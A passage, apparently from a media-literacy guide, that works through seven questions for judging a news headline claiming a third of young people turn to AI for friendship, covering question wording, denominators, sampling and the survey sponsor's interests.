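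Robb and Mann also point out that harm to even a small percentage of teenagers would affect many people. The United States has roughly 20 million 13- to 17-year-olds, so one in a thousand is about 20,000. Prevalence matters more for other decisions, such as how many counsellors schools should train.

### Seven questions for a headline

On 23 September 2026 a British news site published Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds*. These questions can be asked of any such headline, and the answers here come from the article:

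1. What did respondents read? The article has 35% of young people using "an AI companion" but doesn't give the question. "Friendship" is the headline's word. The difference could be large, because 72% of Robb and Mann's teenagers had used a companion and only 9% said they used or saw one as a friend.
2. Whose behaviour is it? The respondents' own, apparently, with no friends included.
3. Who is the percentage a percentage of? The 35% covers everyone surveyed. The article also reports that 60% feel more comfortable sharing problems with AI than with friends and family, but that is 60% of companion users, or 21% of everyone.
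4. What period does it cover? "Now turning" suggests a rise. The article compares the number of close relationships in 2023 and 2025, but gives no earlier figure for AI companions.
5. Who took part? More than 7,100 teenagers and young adults in 11 countries, including India, Mexico and Nigeria. The article doesn't explain how the researchers recruited them, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative.
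6. Who did the research, and what would they like to be true? The president of Young Life, the Christian organisation behind the survey, concludes that young people want "trusted, consistent adults", which is what a youth ministry hopes to provide. He may be right, but it is worth asking for the questionnaire.
7. How did the researchers deal with false answers? The article mentions no checks. The figure was highest, at 45%, among 13- to 15-year-olds, who may use companions more or may joke more.

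A more accurate headline would be "A third of young people in 11-country survey say they use an AI companion".
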